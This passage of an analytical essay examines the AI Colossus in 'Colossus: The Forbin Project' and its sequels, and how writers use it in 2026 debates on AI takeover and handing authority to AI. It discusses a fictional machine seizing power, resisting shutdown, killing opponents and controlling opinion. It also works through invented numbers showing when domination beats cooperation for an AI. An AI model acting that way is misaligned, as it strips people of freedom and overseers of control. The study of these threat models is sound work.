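The prediction fits awkwardly with the speech's claim that man is his own worst enemy, because it relies on man to look after his own interests. Colossus could answer that each person or country pursues its own interests and that together they produce a war nobody wants. That is a reasonable account of an arms race, but it depends on a distinction between people that the word "man" obscures.

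Someone who defends a ruler only for personal gain does not love it. People might still come to love Colossus sincerely, but this would not make them free. Pettit borrows an argument from Isaiah Berlin about a prisoner who wants to escape. If freedom meant only being able to do what you want, the prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison, even though he would still be locked in.

Later approval sometimes seems to help justify interference, as when an adult is glad that a parent once dragged them out of the road. But people's approval of Colossus's seizure of power is good evidence that the seizure was good only if they would probably not have approved of a bad one. Suppose you think Colossus is equally likely to rule well or badly. If free people would approve of a good ruler 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, their approval raises the chance that it rules well to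 75%. Now suppose Colossus controls what people hear and kills its opponents, so that they would approve 99% of the time if it ruled well and 95% if it ruled badly. Their approval then raises the chance only to about 51%.

Parents also shape their children's opinions, so the fact that Colossus shapes its subjects' opinions does not by itself make their approval worthless. But grown children can meet other families, compare them with their own and decide that their parents were wrong. Colossus's subjects have no other world to compare with theirs, and the people most likely to object may be dead. Even if everyone left sincerely approved, they could not approve on behalf of those people. Their approval might give Colossus some authority from then on, provided that they could also withdraw it.

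### Colossus after five years

Jones explored how people would react to the machine's rule in two sequels to his novel, not to the film: *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977). The first opens five years after the takeover. Colossus has abolished war and poverty, and a group called the Sect worships it. According to Dellinger, people regard "Father Forbin" as its apostle. Forbin, who shouted "Never!", now works for the machine and has largely accepted its rule, although he despises the cult.

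Colossus's prediction is partly right, but the worship is hard to separate from fear. According to Hachette's description of *The Fall of Colossus*, the Sect enforces the machine's word and hunts for traitors. Surveillance is constant, Colossus has banned art, and the penalty for opposing it is beheading. The Sect also undermines the claim about pride, since ordinary people now have to fear other humans who outrank them because they serve the machine.

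A secret group called the Fellowship resists Colossus, and one of its leaders is Markham, now Forbin's wife. Its members risk their lives to bring down a ruler that has ended war and poverty, which is difficult to explain by self-interest. Colossus has trouble understanding such behaviour and runs cruel experiments on human emotion, years after it had predicted love. In one that Dellinger describes, it tests whether an artist will give his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*. He does, which contradicts what Colossus had told the world, that self-interest was man's most enduring trait.

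Forbin and the Fellowship then use instructions from Mars to disable Colossus, and discover that it had foreseen a Martian threat and was preparing to meet it. The Martians arrive and demand half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill about a quarter of the population. This supports Noessel's presumption of superior foresight, but also his demand for explanation. If Colossus had told Forbin about the threat, he might not have helped disable it.

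Forbin's colleague Blake eventually reactivates the original Colossus. Colossus first decides to let the Martians take the oxygen, because humans will need Mars as a refuge when the Sun expands. Forbin dies destroying the collecting machine, and Colossus and the Martians agree on a much slower method that spares human life. Summaries differ on how far Colossus had already gone in seeking a compromise, so it is unclear whether Forbin's defiance changed its mind.

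At the end of the trilogy, Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves. This is a better arrangement than the one in the broadcast because humans chose to switch the machine back on, and its guardianship is supposed to end, as a parent's does. But Blake and a small team made that choice in an emergency, and Dellinger does not mention anyone other than Colossus who could decide when people are ready.

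## How the speech is used in arguments about AI takeover

Writers on AI use the speech, and the plot that leads to it, to ask how a machine that people built for a good purpose could end up ruling them. They have mostly ignored the speech's claims about freedom.

### What the designers got wrong

In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, the AI researcher David Pynadath jokingly recommends Colossus as a role model for other evil machines and treats the broadcast as a lesson in argumentation. He admires how the machine shows people the benefits of their enslavement, but doubts that it needed so much intelligence. Because it controlled the world's nuclear weapons, he writes, it could have done as well with one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X."

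The rule would not have helped Colossus find Guardian or notice the dummy triggers. But it is a useful check on arguments that attribute AI takeover to superior intelligence alone, because the President gave Colossus control of the American missiles without Colossus having to outwit anyone.

Pynadath also compares Colossus with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). An astronaut can shut down the higher functions of HAL, which came out of a space programme, but Colossus, a military project, cannot be shut down this way. Pynadath therefore jokes that an evil AI should look for funders who are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself". The underlying argument is that rivalry gives people a reason to remove safeguards they would otherwise want.

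Spencer, the Australian air force officer, quotes the opening of the broadcast without joking and finds five errors behind it:

1. The designers thought people could define every complication of present and future life.
2. They trusted their design to be perfect, so they left no way to correct it, upgrade it or stop it.
3. They did not expect a machine modelled on human thinking to develop human traits, such as its affinity with Guardian.
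4. They overlooked its instinct for survival.
5. They tried to fit the whole of human behaviour into a simple mission statement.

Spencer offers two diagnoses: the mission statement was at fault, or Colossus developed a will to survive that nobody had given it. A better mission statement might have prevented the trouble only if the first is correct.

In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) sort real and fictional failures by their consequences, the degree of human intent, how preventable they were and when in a product's life they arose. They describe Colossus as an AI that "imprisons humanity to end conflict". They attribute the same goal to VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, and to the robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947). They classify Colossus as a failure that causes mental, emotional, social and cultural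 harm, arises partly from negligence and partly from intent, and is very hard to prevent.

They leave out physical harm, which by their own definition includes loss of life, although Colossus kills thousands of people. "Great difficulty" is also doubtful, since an off switch would have prevented most of the plot. They are more helpful on when the failure happens. They place it both at the concept stage, where the question is whether the project was a good idea at all, and in operation, while Spencer looks mainly for flaws in the design.

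### Did Colossus follow its goal or change it?

The usual diagnosis is goal misspecification. Suppose a machine scores each plan only by its chance of preventing war, and that patient diplomacy has a 95% chance while threatening everyone with death has a 99% chance. The machine chooses the threats because its score doesn't count the people it kills or the freedom it takes away. If its makers take off ten points for seizing power, diplomacy wins by 95 to 89. But a plan to kill everyone scores 100, or 90 if it also involves seizing power, so it beats the threats either way. Unless the makers also take off points for killing people, the machine would choose that plan even with the penalty for seizing power if diplomacy's chance fell slightly, to below 90%.

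Commentators disagree about how hard it is to write a complete list of such deductions. Data Skeptic's *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an article from a data science podcast, compares the film to stories about wishes that go wrong and describes the genre as frustrating. It suggests that anyone could word a wish safely with the help of a few attorneys. Spencer disagrees, and so do the hosts of the film podcast The Next Reel. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (2026), Pete Wright argues that people cannot think of every case in which a machine will need a guardrail. Legal practice supports Spencer and Wright, since courts spend much of their time on contracts that professionals drafted with care.

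Explaining Colossus's behavior as misspecification assumes that the machine kept its original goal. Noessel thinks it did, writing in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* that Colossus "does exactly what it was programmed to do", which is to prevent war. Similarly, according to The Next Reel's summary of its episode, the machine is frightening because it does not malfunction. According to the University of Southern California page on the film, however, Colossus has become sentient, and this motivates a drive for power and self-preservation. Most of what the machine does is consistent with both readings.

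| What Colossus does | If it only wants to prevent war | If it has acquired other goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for a link to Guardian | It needs to understand the other side's weapons | It is curious, or wants an equal |
| Fires a missile when the governments cut the link | It can prevent war better with Guardian | It refuses to take orders |
| Calls war "wasteful and pointless" | It is explaining its instructions | It has its own opinion of war |
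| Promises to end famine and disease | It is buying cooperation | It wants to improve the world |
| Plans a larger computer on Crete | It needs more capacity to keep the peace | It wants to grow, or to learn |

The wording of the broadcast partly supports the second reading. Colossus says that "the object in constructing me was to prevent war", which describes what its makers wanted and not necessarily what it wants. Pynadath misquotes the line as "My purpose was to prevent war", which removes this distinction. Colossus then says that this object is attained, and goes on to make plans.

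Colossus's promises are harder to explain if its only goal is to prevent war. It would then have no reason to keep people alive once it could manage without their labour, yet it seems to prefer that they live. It could be lying to get workers for Crete. It could also have picked up the wider hopes of Forbin and the President, who both talked about using it for more than defence. The film is vague about what Forbin programmed, so it does not settle the question.

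Noessel regrets that Forbin never asks Colossus whether it is itself at war with humanity. If Colossus had said yes, it would have had to admit it was failing at its purpose. If it had said that war only means fighting between states, it would have shown what its goal left out. Noessel sees no evidence that Colossus can question its goals, which makes the second answer more likely. On balance, a misspecified goal explains most of the plot, but the promises in the broadcast suggest a goal somewhat wider than preventing war.

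### Power as a means

Colossus needs power to pursue whichever goal it has. In her review for the magazine Strange Horizons, Cynthia C. Scott writes that Colossus's objective "also includes absolute power", but she explains that it cannot bring peace without controlling humanity. In that case, power is a means to peace rather than a second objective.

In *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, Noessel finds this instrumental convergence in the plot. He counts killing people to control the rest as another example, and adds that Forbin's team had done nothing to prevent any of this. Self-preservation fits the same pattern, because Colossus cannot prevent wars if someone switches it off. Spencer calls it an instinct, but Colossus would have this reason to protect itself without one.

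Andy Nelson of The Next Reel wonders why a logical machine would order the executed programmers' bodies left in view for a day. He finds it terrifying that a computer might think at that level. The display frightens other people out of plotting, which would help a machine with almost any goal.

Instrumental convergence therefore weakens the University of Southern California page's reading. If almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power, then the fact that it seeks power is little evidence of which goal it has. To find out, we would have to see what Colossus does when more power no longer helps to keep the peace, and the film ends before then. Jones's sequels are separate stories from the film, but in them Colossus is still running experiments on human emotion years after it has abolished war, which suggests a wider goal.

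### Objections to the scenario

The University of Southern California page also calls the film's critique "so obvious and implausible at its center as to be disarmingly ineffectual". It argues that the danger of computers becoming too clever would hardly have seemed close in 1970. It calls it implausible that both superpowers would give a machine irrevocable control of their missiles, or that the President would be so calm about it.

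The complaint about distance is less convincing now that companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligent AI. The complaint about irrevocable control is much stronger. Noessel, who admires the film, also asks who could have thought it a good idea to make Colossus impossible to unplug. Fear of sabotage only partly explains the design, because a government would also have a motive to keep a way to unplug the machine itself.

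Data Skeptic instead questions whether a clever machine would choose domination. It first describes Colossus's task as ending all the world's ills, which is much broader than the task in the film, but its main argument assumes only that someone has asked a machine to minimise war. Such a machine could learn game theory and would probably see that cooperation suits everyone better. If it ruled as a dictator, it would have to spend a lot of effort predicting how people might resist, and one mistake could get it unplugged. The article accepts that a machine might still choose domination if it had irrational preferences or false information, or if it were so strong that people were no threat to it. It suggests that science-fiction writers pick the last case because it makes a better story.

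The plot supports part of this. Colossus faces an overload program and a sabotage campaign, and it needs people to build its new computer, so it has reason to avoid making enemies. But cooperation is also risky for Colossus. The governments cut its link to Guardian before it had threatened anyone, and they might later find a way to do more. The comparison also depends on the machine's goal and how much of it cooperation would achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cooperation would certainly achieve 80% of the goal, while domination would achieve all of it nine times in ten and none of it otherwise. Domination would then be better, since it would achieve 90% on average. If domination failed one time in three, cooperation would be better. Colossus has missiles and a sealed mountain, so it could reasonably expect to fail less often than that.

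A third objection is that modern AI understands people too well to make this kind of mistake. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model list 824 works of science fiction and science writing, including *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a machine behaves well or badly. The model then wrote questions from memory about the choices those machines faced, with good and bad answers. Three human raters labelled answers to only 51 of the 9,056 questions, and those 51 came from six other works, including *2001* and *The Terminator*.

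On the answers where the raters agreed, the fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, matched it 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when given an amended version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to follow. When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, without giving it the laws, its score fell to 23.3%.

None of these figures is about Colossus, but one question happens to resemble its case. The model that wrote the question gave Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, the motive of preserving life on the planet, although in the film Skynet is protecting itself. When given rules to follow, Gemini approved of Skynet holding back the missiles and explaining its concerns to humanity.

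The model also labelled the causes of bad decisions across the fiction. The most common was misinterpreted directives, at 14.8%, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6%. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that misreading directives is not a realistic failure for modern AI. That may be true of crude misreadings, but Colossus seems to understand people well. It predicts that they will complain about losing their freedom and has a reply ready. The problem is that it gives their complaint no weight. A test of whether a model can identify the answer people prefer does not show how the model would act if it controlled missiles.

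### Would a takeover announce itself?

A threat works only if people know about it, so a ruler who relies on threats must eventually announce them. Noessel observes that Colossus is too powerful to need to hide. That is true by the time of the broadcast, but in the days before it Colossus kept quiet about the sabotage. When it introduces itself as World Control, resistance already has little chance, so anyone who waited for such an announcement before acting would probably be too late.

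An AI that did not depend on fear might never make a speech like Colossus's. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a sudden betrayal or a plan by the machines to take power. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse lose out to competitors. States have looked after their citizens partly because they need workers and taxpayers, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would need them less. People might not stop this even if they noticed it, because companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

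Colossus has to address the world because it is a single ruler with demands. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be nobody to make a speech and no demand to refuse. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The broadcast is a poor guide to what either kind of loss would look like to the people living through it, because its listeners know who rules them.

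### Delegation and seizure in 2026

Several writers returned to the film in 2026 because of public arguments about AI. Roysdon, in CrimeReads, connects it with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. On 8 September Coxon accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon did not make the connection to the film, and Roysdon notes that people on social media were more likely to mention Skynet. *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970* (2026), an October blog post by "Thanks for that, Jim", suggests that the film may be the most prophetic ever made. The post describes a president who lets an inventor talk him into giving an AI control of the country's defences, after which the AI takes control of the rest.

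In November, AI leaders argued about whether people should willingly hand over decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. They argue that once AI can clearly prevent disasters better than people can, refusing becomes irrational, which is almost the same case the President makes for Colossus. They compare handing over authority to giving up driving when self-driving cars are safer.

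Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice self-determination for "efficiency or security". In the broadcast, Colossus asks people to make that sacrifice. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. None of these leaders appears to have mentioned the film.

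Some people who expect a handover do not welcome it. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls the expectation a "silent consensus" and says that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who would rather not live under an AI but prefers it to everyone dying. Colossus offers the same two outcomes, but the employee is predicting them, while Colossus will kill people itself if they refuse its rule. Still, someone who is helping to build the AI is also partly responsible for the lack of a third outcome.

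Williams (2026) doubts Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Williams uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control, and repeats an estimate by one writer, Teslo, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. The figure does not come from a survey.

Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that a "transfer" of key decisions from humans to machines could happen soon. The word covers both giving and taking, and the film shows both. The President willingly gives Colossus control of the American missiles, and Colossus begins seizing power when he tries to cut its link with Guardian. It makes every later seizure with weapons that the two governments had given their machines.

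According to Castro, Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The President's decision in the film complicates this distinction. He also thought he was delegating a task, but it gave Colossus control of nuclear weapons and he had no way to take it back, whereas a self-driving car has much less power and its owner can sell it.

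Weapons are the hardest case for the distinction. Mills reports that in February Amodei said fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. Amodei has also called for democratic oversight of AI. Still, the same kind of rivalry produced Colossus and Guardian in the film.
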